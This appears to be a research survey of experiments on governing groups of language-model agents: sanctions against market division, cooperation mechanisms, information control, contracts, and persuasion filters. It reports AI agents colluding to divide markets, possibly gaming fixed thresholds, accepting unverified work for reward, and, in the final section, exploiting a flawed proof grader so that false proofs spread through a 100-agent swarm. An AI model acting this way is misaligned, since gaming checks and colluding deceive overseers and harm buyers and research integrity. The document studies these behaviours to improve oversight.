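This is a context-dependent sanctioned rule. Software can carry out only the last two parts, and they do not quite match the first four. The rule requires firms to choose independently, but the detector cannot observe how a firm chose. A firm that specializes because one good is cheaper for it to make can therefore trigger the same penalty as a firm keeping to an unspoken bargain.

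### From detection to suspension

The detector is an ordinary program, not a language model. It looks for four patterns:

- The firms sharply change their output in the same direction in a single round.
- The firms' outputs of a good stay close together for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the market for a good.
- A firm concentrates on one good.

In each round, every firm receives a notice that lists its own and its rival's standing, the penalties, and advice on how to recover. The firms then choose quantities, and the detector checks the public record. If it finds a pattern, the enforcement software checks whether the rule file allows the corresponding move and applies it. The market then sets prices, and the firms update their notes.

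| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | A public notice, with no charge | Expires after a set time |
| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Good conduct, or credits |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a set time, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

A firm's fine rises through the three rates as it repeats violations. A firm earns a credit after improving for two rounds in a row, can hold up to three, and can spend one to lower its fine by one level. It gets no relief while one firm dominates a market too heavily.

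Full division of the market earns each firm 356 more per round than competition does. The lowest fine, 35%, costs a firm 630 on a profit of 1,800, which is more than it gains from division in any round in which the institution charges the fine. Whether the fines satisfy the deterrence condition over a whole run depends on how often the institution charges them.

### Measuring collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run on two measures. **Concentration** is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good. With two firms, it is 0.5 if they split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. **Specialization** is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by average) of a firm's output across the two goods. It is 0 if the firm makes both goods equally and 1 if it makes only one.

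Competing firms specialize a little too, because their costs differ. In this market, competition gives a concentration of 0.54 and a specialization of 0.27. The score for each measure is its excess over that level, as a proportion. If concentration is 0.81, for example, the excess is about 0.5. The two scores then place the run in one of five tiers:

| Tier | Specialization excess | Or concentration excess | Or both together |
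|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | Zero or less, and the same for concentration | – | – |
| 1, mild | Above 0 | Above 0 | – |
| 2, moderate | Above 0.25 | Above 0.15 | – |
| 3, strong | Above 0.75 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.50 and 0.30 |
| 4, severe | Above 1.50 | Above 0.80 | Above 1.00 and 0.50 |

### Results

The institution greatly reduced market division, while the prohibition had little effect on average. Each column covers 90 runs.

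| | Ungoverned | Prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean concentration excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Mean specialization excess (higher firm) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The mean tier under the institution was the lowest of the three in every configuration:

| Firms | Ungoverned | Prohibition | Institution |
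|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The prohibition had a small effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between models. Grok firms divided the market less when the prompt forbade it, while GPT-5 Mini firms divided it more. Mixing models did not reliably prevent firms from dividing the market.

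The institution acted in 81 of its 90 runs, and the first penalty took effect around round 5 on average. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but only 12 suspensions. The software blocked another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

Suspension is the only outright restriction in the system, so the experiment is mainly a test of notices and fines. The threat of suspension may still have mattered, since the notices mentioned it. Suspending a firm in a two-firm market has a drawback, because it makes the other firm a monopolist. Under the market's formulas, the remaining firm would earn the most by making 55 units of its cheaper good and 45 of the other. Prices would rise from 63.3 to 72.5 and 77.5, and buyers would gain less than half of what they gain under competition.

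### What the score leaves out

Two of the detector's four patterns, dominance and specialization, are also the measures that determine the tier. The institution therefore penalized firms on the same measures that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to judge its success, and it advised firms in its notices to diversify across goods. The results show that firms responded to this pressure, but not that buyers benefited.

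The market's formulas make the difference clear. In the table, buyers' gain is the consumer surplus from both goods in one round.

| Each firm's output (cheaper good, other good) | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (46.7, 26.7) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| Full division (60, 0) | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Division with high output (80, 5) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 | 4 |
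| Equal quotas (30, 30) | 70 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 0 |

The third row reflects a reported result. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Lin's firms often produced more than a monopolist would and settled at roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The score counts this as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less than they would under competition. In the last row, the firms hold output down to the monopoly level and split it equally. Buyers lose as much as under full division, yet the score would place the run in the tier for no evidence of collusion. The detector might still flag these firms because their outputs stay close together.

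The reported profits do not show whether the ungoverned firms were exploiting buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report an average total profit of 79,829 per ungoverned run and 66,815 under the institution, and they attribute the difference to lost gains from collusion and to fines. They also report a "profit excess" of 26.63 for ungoverned runs, which seems to mean that firms earned almost 28 times the competitive profit. That ratio matches the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from one round, 2,889 for the two firms together.

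Total profit in an ungoverned run therefore equaled about 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. One of the printed notices comes from round 25, so that run lasted at least 25 rounds. The firms earned about 11% more than competing firms would have if all runs lasted exactly 25 rounds, but 8% less if they lasted 30. We could answer the question directly from prices or buyers' gains, but the pooled results include neither.

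The threshold for recovery was also lenient. Firms could get relief once concentration fell to 0.65, which is 21% above the competitive level and still counts as moderate collusion. Average concentration under the institution was about 0.63, which is consistent with firms learning to stay just inside the limit but doesn't prove that they did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

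### Six configurations, but only three models

The 90 runs per regime mostly show how the tested models behave, because they consist of sets of 15 runs with the same models and nearly the same prompts. They are much weaker evidence about whether the institution would work on a different model. A test that treats the runs as independent puts the probability of so large a difference in mean tier arising by chance at about 5 in a quadrillion, but it does not account for this repetition.

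Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also treated each configuration as a single observation. If the institution made no difference, each configuration would be equally likely to come out better or worse, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns would be equally likely. All six came out better. Only one other pattern, all six coming out worse, is as extreme, so the *p*-value is 2/64, or about 0.031. This is the lowest value the test can give with six configurations, however large the improvement.

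Even this may overstate the evidence, because the six configurations use only three models. If each model counted as one observation, three improvements out of three would give a *p*-value of 2/8, or 0.25. It is encouraging that the effect is in the same direction each time, but testing more model families would add more evidence than running these three again.

### Notices or fines?

The institution differed from the prohibition in its feedback as well as its penalties. A firm under the institution learned that it was under review, what to change and how many more good rounds it needed. Under the prohibition, it got the same text in every round and never learned whether its output counted as market division. In round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm got a notice showing a penalty rate of 100%, although it had last been fined in round 11. If that firm was still responding to the institution, it may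 have been responding more to the notice than to any recent fine.

To separate the two effects, an experimenter could run the market with notices alone, fines alone, both, and neither. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a small set of trials that varied parts of the institution, including how prominently it displayed fines, but they do not report the results. They chose the institution's settings by screening several versions for their effect on severe market division, whereas they used a single fixed text for the prohibition. They then collected fresh runs for the final comparison, which makes the result less likely to reflect a lucky choice of version.

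*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of warnings from the effect of financial penalties. It studied a market where two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices instead of quantities. In one condition, the prompt warned that a regulator was monitoring the market. In another, a penalty for persistently high prices was deducted from the firms' profits, but the firms were not told about it. In the index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

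| | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty only | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

The hidden penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, even though it took less than 5% of profits on average in the last 50 rounds. A financial penalty can evidently work without notices, and a warning alone can have some effect. Garra did not test the two together, and with only one model and seven runs per version, it is uncertain which works better.

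The firms' instructions had a larger effect than either the warning or the penalty. The results above come from a prompt that told firms not to undermine profitability. With a prompt that instead pointed out that lower prices sell more, the index was −0.17 without any regulator, a drop of 0.74. A governor that can inspect or set agents' instructions may therefore achieve more than one that can only fine them. Garra also added a third seller with random prices near the competitive level. This pushed the other two below the competitive benchmark for the new market, but a governor cannot always create another seller.

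In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) got a different result in a task without a market. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing the complete record. The record was too long to send, so they should always have refused. But they earned 10 points for each correct verdict and learned to accept anyway. After a pair had done this twice, Cahyono introduced a penalty of 10 points for each improper acceptance. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

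| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, but it was a weak deterrent because it only cancelled the usual reward for accepting good work. Adding the message made a large difference with GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one with the other two models. The experiment did not include a version with the message alone, so these results do not show whether the penalty was needed.

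In Garra's market, firms changed their behaviour after losses alone, without an explanation, while in Cahyono's task one model changed only when it learned the reason. A firm can find out that high prices have become less profitable by trying different prices, but an agent that sees a lower score for a verdict may have more trouble working out why. The market-division experiment combined notices with fines, and neither study can show how much each contributed.

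### When a written prohibition works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that agents under pressure to maximize profit do not reliably obey written prohibitions. Their results support this for three models and one wording of the prohibition, but a separate study suggests that the conclusion does not apply to every model. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) used a pricing market much like Garra's, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. They took a prompt about maximizing profit and added an instruction to avoid collusion.

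With GPT-5.4, a plain instruction lowered the average price from 1.554 to 1.474, practically the competitive level. With a small DeepSeek model, the same instruction raised the average price from 1.669 to 1.900, while the firms' profits fell. Riemer and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the small model less rational. GPT-5.4 had a fairly easy task, because the firms saw an initial round of prices near the competitive level and only had to stay there, but the instruction was enough for that model in that market. A plain instruction was also enough in Abdullah X's file-routing test, where the best written rule led to no violations.

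The prohibition on market division may have been harder to follow because specialization is a matter of degree. Even competing firms make 1.75 times as much of their cheaper good as of the other. A firm given only the written ban has to guess how much specialization is too much, whereas a firm under the institution learns from its notices whether it has exceeded the limit.

Riemer and colleagues also tried fines, with less success than Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. A language model acting as a "warden" set the fines, and the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. In one version with three firms, prices were higher with the warden than without it. But the warden was instructed to fine as little as possible, and its fines took only about 3% to 5% of profits, while the institution's took 35% to 100%. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the size of the fines than to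 the type of market. Garra's hidden penalty was about as small as the warden's fines but worked much better, perhaps because it followed a fixed formula and rose with the overcharge.

### Collusion that has already formed

None of these studies repeats the market-division experiment, and no independent replication appears to exist. Cahyono's results also raise the question of whether the institution could end a market division that is already established. The original design leaves this open because the institution was in force from the first round, so it mostly had to prevent division from taking hold. A regulator usually arrives later, after firms have settled into a pattern.

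Cahyono tested what happens when the reward for collusion ends after agents have started to collude. Even when the agents learned there would be no more rewards, pairs accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds with the three models. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. Removing the obstacle that had made the rule impossible to follow did too. Once the agents could send complete records, they read them and rejected nearly all faulty work.

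The firms in the market experiment also carried notes from round to round, so an institution introduced in round 30 might face firms whose notes already included advice to stay out of each other's markets. Fines might eventually change those notes, but the change could take longer than the roughly five rounds the institution needed to impose its first penalty.

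## Experiments comparing ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents

The sanctions experiment tested one institution in one market, so it cannot show how other arrangements would have compared. It was also meant to stop agents from cooperating, whereas most such experiments are meant to help them cooperate. CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, allows direct comparisons because it has the same models play the same games and changes only the arrangement.

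### Four games and six models

Two of the games are the three-player common pot and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The other two require more steps of reasoning.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, each receives that amount. Otherwise, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a player who switches to $4 gets $6. The same reasoning favours $3 over $4 and $2 over $3, so two players who follow it to the end both name $2 and get $2 each.

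In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the trustee shares, each gets 10. If the investor invests and the trustee keeps everything, the trustee gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. The trustee does better by keeping the returns whatever the investor does, so an investor who realizes this does not invest, and each gets 4.

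Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning and counted the two versions as separate models. They told each model to maximize its own points. The models played in mixed groups and against copies of themselves, and made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

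The simplest mechanism is repetition. After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again, so a game lasts five rounds on average. They can see what happened in the last three rounds. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for the rest of the game. If neither defects, each can expect 2 points in each of five rounds, or 10 in total. A player who defects immediately can expect 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four remaining rounds, or 7 in total.

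Under the reputation mechanism, players get a new partner every round and see that partner's recent record. A record of defection can be misleading, because the partner may have been punishing someone who cheated. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions, one that shows only the partner's own recent rounds and one that also shows the histories of the players the partner met.

A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B has delegated, A gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then defects for B.

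Contracts are agreements to pay one another depending on what each player does, like the mutual payments described earlier. The models propose and vote on the terms of both mediators and contracts, and a player can still refuse to delegate to a mediator or reject the winning contract.

None of the mechanisms in CoopEval removes an action from the original game or brings in outside money. The paper therefore does not test a governor's restrictions, fines or subsidies, though its contracts are incentives that the agents fund themselves.

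Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can each sustain any outcome that is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too, if players are likely enough to play again. Bad equilibria are still possible. If all players expect the others to defect and reject any contract, no player gains by cooperating or accepting a contract alone.

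### Contracts did best and reputation did worst

The scores below use the same scale for all four games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result of a calculation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
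| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Most of the cooperation without a mechanism came from GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Users abandon it as they switch to models with higher payoffs, so the score falls further. With a mechanism, the same switching raises the score almost to 1. In this calculation, the rise comes from users moving to models that already do well with one another, not from any model learning, so a population of weaker models might not reach the same level.

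Some models also benefited much more than others, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557, partly because it was sometimes too generous, and GPT-4o scored lowest, at 0.450. GPT-4o also scored lowest under mediation (0.243) and repetition (0.496). A governor seeking the highest total would choose contracts, but one prioritizing the worst-off model would choose repetition, where the lowest score was slightly higher.

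Contracts worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the common-pot game, 94% of the contracts that models proposed would have made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. The problem with mediators was that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to them, even after the group had chosen one.

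The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record at all. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although theory predicts the opposite. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests that models cope better with mechanisms whose effects are easy to see. A model can read in a contract what each action will cost, but it has to work out what a partner's history implies about the next move.

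Tewolde adds that the benchmark compares particular versions of each mechanism. For example, the reputation systems gave the models no shared standard for judging a record, and a version with one might work much better. Three repeats of each match-up also provide little evidence about any single pairing, though the averages combine results from many pairings.

### Controlling what agents are told

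A governor can also control how much of the history each agent sees, without changing the payoffs or available actions. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Modulation*, trained a governor to do this by reinforcement learning. In their 2024 preprint, *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, twenty agents run by Llama 3 70B play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a random network for 20 steps, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

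At each step, the governor chooses what each agent sees before acting. It can show the agent nothing, the last round with its partner, the last round plus both players' long-run cooperation rates, or the last round plus the rates of the agent and all its neighbours. The governor's objective is the agents' total payoff over time.

Before training the governor, Chen and colleagues checked how agents respond to this information. The table shows how often an agent cooperated. In the last two columns, the agent also learned that both it and its neighbours had cooperated rarely (less than 33% of the time) or often (more than 66%).

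| Last round | Last round only | Cooperation rare | Cooperation frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Both defected | 49% | 0% | 100% |

One extra line of history can therefore switch the same agent in the same game from always cooperating to always defecting. To increase cooperation, a governor should show good records and hide bad ones. Chen and colleagues report that their trained governor produced significantly more cooperation than fixed rules about what to show.

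But some fixed rules should already do fairly well. If agents see only the last round, two agents that have both defected each cooperate about half the time, so both cooperate about a quarter of the time. According to the table, they then keep cooperating. The governor's advantage over a rule like this matters more than its advantage over showing agents nothing.

Chen and colleagues argue that this approach preserves the agents' autonomy because they remain free to choose either action. But the agents base their choices on facts that someone else selected for a purpose. Their prompt did not mention the governor. An agent that knew bad records tended to disappear could treat a missing record as a bad sign, which would make the method less effective. The agents also had no way to share histories with each other, which agents on an open network could do.

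In follow-up work to CoopEval, Tewolde and collaborators gave agents a score for how similar their decisions were to another agent's. Cooperation generally rose with the score, which is consistent with the argument about near-copies. But it rose about as much when the score was arbitrary, so the agents were not checking whether the score gave them a reason to cooperate.

### Contributing in turn

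In the games described so far, agents choose at the same time. In *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), three small models work on the same task one after another. Each agent sees either the previous agent's answer or all the earlier ones, and the last agent's answer counts as the group's. The models are SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen3 (8 billion).

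During training, agent *i* receives the reward

−*ℓᵢ* + (*ρ*/*n*)*C* − *P*·[*C* < *B*] + *γ*(*cᵢ*/*B*)*C*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the effort an agent spends on its own answer, *cᵢ* is that answer's score, and *C* is the score of the final answer. The agent loses *P* if *C* falls below a threshold *B*. The second term works like the common pot. With three agents and *ρ* = 1.5, an extra point on the final score brings each agent only half a point, so an agent might prefer to save effort. The last term counters this by rewarding an agent more when both its own answer and the group's answer are good. Liang and colleagues prove that when *γ*, *ρ* and *P* are large enough, the only equilibrium is one in which every agent contributes.

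The method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 79% to 93% when agents saw only the previous answer, and from 77% to 96% when they saw all previous answers. The gains on a general knowledge test were smaller, from 72% to 78% and from 71% to 72% respectively. These comparisons are only between using the whole method and not using it, so they do not separate the effect of the reward for cooperation from the effect of training in general.

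The effect of giving agents a full view depended on the task. With the models in the order SmolLM2, Llama, Qwen3, a full view raised the score on programming tasks from 67% to 74% but lowered it on general knowledge from 75% to 69%. Which model went last made a bigger difference. General-knowledge scores fell to between 44% and 56% when the smallest model gave the final answer, whichever view the agents had.

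Liang and colleagues tested teamwork among the three models, which had no separate owners and no reason of their own to hold back. They measured correct answers instead of what each agent gained or lost, and they say they want to coordinate language models, not solve the public goods problem in general. Their results therefore provide little evidence about agents that would profit from letting others do the work.

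### Contracts that agents can break

In an earlier experiment, *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let selfish GPT-4 agents propose a contract before each round, under which agents paid for uncooperative actions. Each game had a fixed form of contract, and the proposer chose only the size of the payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector paid the other player. In a public goods game, agents paid for whatever they failed to invest. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, an agent paid for picking an apple in a sparse area.

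The other agents voted on the proposed contract. If it passed, agents could still break it, but software then transferred the payment automatically. In this report's terms, the agents wrote themselves a sanctioned rule.

| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 | 200% |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 | 40% |
| Harvest | 10.32 | 13.72 | 33% |

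The percentages are hard to compare because each game has its own scale. In the public goods game, five agents could have earned a total of 100 by investing everything and 0 by investing nothing. They earned 60 even without a contract, so the dilemma was much less severe in practice than in CoopEval, where newer models defected almost every time.

When agents could sign contracts, they invested everything in 80% of the public goods runs. In one run, however, an agent refused to sign and kept its money, and the others then did the same. In Harvest, contracts made the apples last 18 rounds on average instead of 13. When Yan and colleagues let only half the agents use contracts, those agents earned about 29% more than the rest. The excluded agents responded by picking apples more aggressively, so a contract among some agents can lead the others to compete with them.

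The agents did worse when given more freedom in drafting contracts, such as choosing partners or how long a contract would run. CoopEval's later results suggest that newer models can often write good contracts from scratch, at least for simple games. The older experiment used only GPT-4, with just five to ten runs per condition, so it mainly shows that the idea could work with language models at all.

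### Screening attempts to persuade

Persuasion is another way to increase cooperation, and one that a governor may want to limit. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulate a network of 80 agents and have a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write plans for influencing them. Every ten steps, software adds variants of the model's plan, including some designed to break the rules, to make a pool of six. One plan from the pool then goes out to the network.

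The experiment compares three ways of choosing the plan:

- **Unconstrained:** choose whatever is expected to raise cooperation most.
- **Filter only:** reject plans that use fear, exaggeration, misleading claims or too much intensity, and choose the most intense of the rest.
- **Full system:** apply the same filter, then weigh the expected cooperation against signs of manipulation and pressure. The system also cuts the strength of each message by 30% and makes its effect fade faster.

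The unconstrained version chose a fear-based plan every time and produced the most cooperation. De Curtò and de Zarzà instead rank the versions by a composite score that multiplies cooperation by autonomy, integrity and fairness.

| | Unconstrained | Filter only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
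| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Composite score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

The composite reverses the order, but much of that reversal follows from the formulas. The 80 agents are not language models. Each cooperates with probability

*σ*(−0.25 + 2.1*p* + 0.85*es*)

where *p* is the agent's disposition to cooperate, *e* is its accumulated exposure to messages, *s* is its susceptibility, and *σ* turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Autonomy is 1 − 0.18 × (the average of *es*). The same quantity, *es*, therefore raises cooperation and lowers autonomy. The full system reduces exposure directly, so it was bound to score well on autonomy. Nobody measured whether an agent could think for itself.

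The ranking also depends on the weight of 0.18. If the weight were 0.09, the filter alone would rank first, with a composite of about 0.749 compared with about 0.747 for the full system. The filter alone would also rank first if the composite were just cooperation multiplied by autonomy, scoring 0.770 compared with 0.758 for the full system and 0.757 for the unconstrained version.

Even with the original formula, the composite averaged 0.726 for the filter and 0.737 for the full system across five repeats, a small difference that could be due to chance. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that a filter alone is insufficient, but these results hardly support that.

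The full-system run was an easy test of the filter. The filter rejected 23 of the 60 plans, and all 23 exceeded the limit on intensity, so the bans on fear and misleading claims were never the only reason for a rejection. A harder test would include calm messages that mislead. The agents also had no payoffs, so they gave up nothing by cooperating and the experiment contains no social dilemma. It does show clearly why a governor should not judge a method by the cooperation rate alone, since the version with the most cooperation achieved it by frightening people, or at least by sending messages labelled as frightening.

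### A protocol that slowed down deals

Rules can also prevent exchanges that would have benefited both sides. In 2026, Harvard Business Review described a simulation in which AI agents looked for business partners on behalf of companies. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information companies disclosed, how much authority the agents had to make decisions, whether agents could see each other's reputations, and how strictly a protocol structured their interaction.

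Of the four measures, only disclosure helped consistently. Greater authority helped mainly when agents had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it, and visible reputations made them more willing to approach a partner and propose a meeting. The structured protocol reduced progress towards deals in the early and middle stages.

This is weak evidence that a restriction can suppress useful exchange. The article does not name the models or give the number of runs or the size of any effect, and the underlying study does not appear to be public. The companies might also have been better off with less progress towards a deal, if the protocol made agents drop unsuitable partners earlier.

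The finding on disclosure does not hold for every kind of information either. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten recent models in trading, bargaining and auctions. They compared rough information, such as another agent's ranking of goods, with the exact value it places on each. In the trading game, exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5 agents' share of possible gains from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol agents' share from 98% to 91%.

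In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Telling agents one another's exact values reduced the gains from trade from 95% to 64% of the maximum with Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97% to 62% with Grok 4.7. Agents used the extra information to demand more. Suppose a seller whose cost is 60 and a buyer who would pay up to 100 learn each other's figures. If the seller asks for 95 and the buyer offers 65, they don't trade, and together they lose a gain of 40.

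Erdogan and colleagues found that the effects differed even between models from the same developer, so a disclosure rule may stop working when users upgrade their models. The two studies are compatible if companies gain from disclosing what they sell and need, but not from disclosing the worst price they would accept.

### Restrictions and incentives in one setting

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the results, so their scores cannot be put in a single ranking.

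| Study | What agents gain | Agents | Models | Could agents evade the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Points in four dilemmas | 2 or 3 per game | Six, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o | They could refuse a contract or mediator, but not escape one they had accepted |
| Chen and colleagues | 5, 3, 1 or 0 points | 20 | Llama 3 70B | No, they had no other source of information |
| Liang and colleagues | A training reward for good answers | 3 | SmolLM2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | They had no separate interests that would make them try |
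| Yan and colleagues | Money or apples | 2 to 5 | GPT-4 | They could break a contract, but then had to pay |
| de Curtò and de Zarzà | Nothing | 80, plus a model that writes messages | Llama 3.3 70B for the messages | No, the filter blocked forbidden plans |
| Harvard Business Review | Progress towards deals | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

In most of these experiments, software enforced the rule perfectly and the agents could not get around it. The results therefore show how agents behave under a rule that works, but they provide little evidence of how well the rule would restrain an agent that looked for ways to evade it.

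None of the six studies independently varies both a restriction and a payment or fine in the same setting. The business simulation varied agents' authority and the strictness of the protocol, which are close to restrictions, but not payments. The experiments with learned payments did not vary restrictions. Oesterle compared road closures with tolls, but the drivers in those simulations were simple programs, not language models.

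*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) puts language-model agents in a freight market and varies how many carriers each can choose from, between 3 and 20, and what the agents are told about those carriers. It recommends keeping the number of options low and showing which carriers have capacity left. Prices respond to congestion, but the experiment does not vary that pricing as a separate policy.

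*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) has four expert sellers compete for four customers who cannot judge what service they need. In some versions, customers can verify what they received, which in standard models of such markets stops sellers from charging for work they did not do. The experiment tests versions with and without this rule, both when customers can recognize sellers from earlier rounds and when they cannot. Sellers with a bad reputation can lose future business, so the experiment tests a restriction together with something like an incentive, though not a fine or subsidy.

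CoopEval's games would suit a comparison of bans and fines. In the traveller's dilemma, a governor could either ban prices below $4 or fine players $4 for naming one. Self-interested players should settle on $4 under either rule, so any difference in language models' behaviour between the two would come from how they respond to a ban and to a fine.

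## What large groups of working agents have shown

In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had set 100 AI agents to work on mathematics to see how a large group collaborates. They had not planned to study cheating, but some of the agents cheated and others tried to stop them. These agents could get around the rules, unlike those in most of the experiments described so far.

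### How the cheating spread

All 100 agents ran on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that they had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. They could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to the other agents.

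The instructions forbade cheating and warned that attempts to bypass verification would earn no credit. Only the grader enforced these rules, and it had a flaw. The group had honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour when one agent found that it could make the grader accept a proof that established nothing. The false proofs went into the library with the others. Agents looking there for good techniques worked out the trick and copied it, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

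Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' count of how the agents behaved:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat, and warned others or protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on honest proofs and never noticed |

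The converts had seen false proofs pass without consequences and concluded that the warning was a bluff. They had also seen honest agents lose problems to cheats that did a fraction of the work. The system's one effective restriction made this worse by closing each problem after the first accepted proof, so no honest agent could replace a false proof with a real one.

### Objectors without any powers

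One whistleblower audited the library, told three other agents that the new proofs contained no mathematics, and stopped working until the organisers restored order. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Others asked the organisers to take credit away from the agents that had cheated and reopen the problems, or suggested repairs to the grader. According to Clark, even some of the agents that had taken up the trick reported the flaw.

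None of this stopped the cheating. The reports went to a feedback channel that nobody read until the run was over. The agents could not dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Warnings may have kept a few agents honest, but they would have had to persuade nearly every agent, because a handful who knew the trick could close all the remaining problems.

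### Graduated sanctions and rules the agents help to make

The Next Web reports that the researchers consider repairing the grader inadequate, because patching flaws becomes a race in which cheats have the advantage of speed and persistence. Their argument has some force here. Few tasks are easier to verify than a proof in Lean, yet the grading system still had a flaw, and a grader of business plans would probably have many more.

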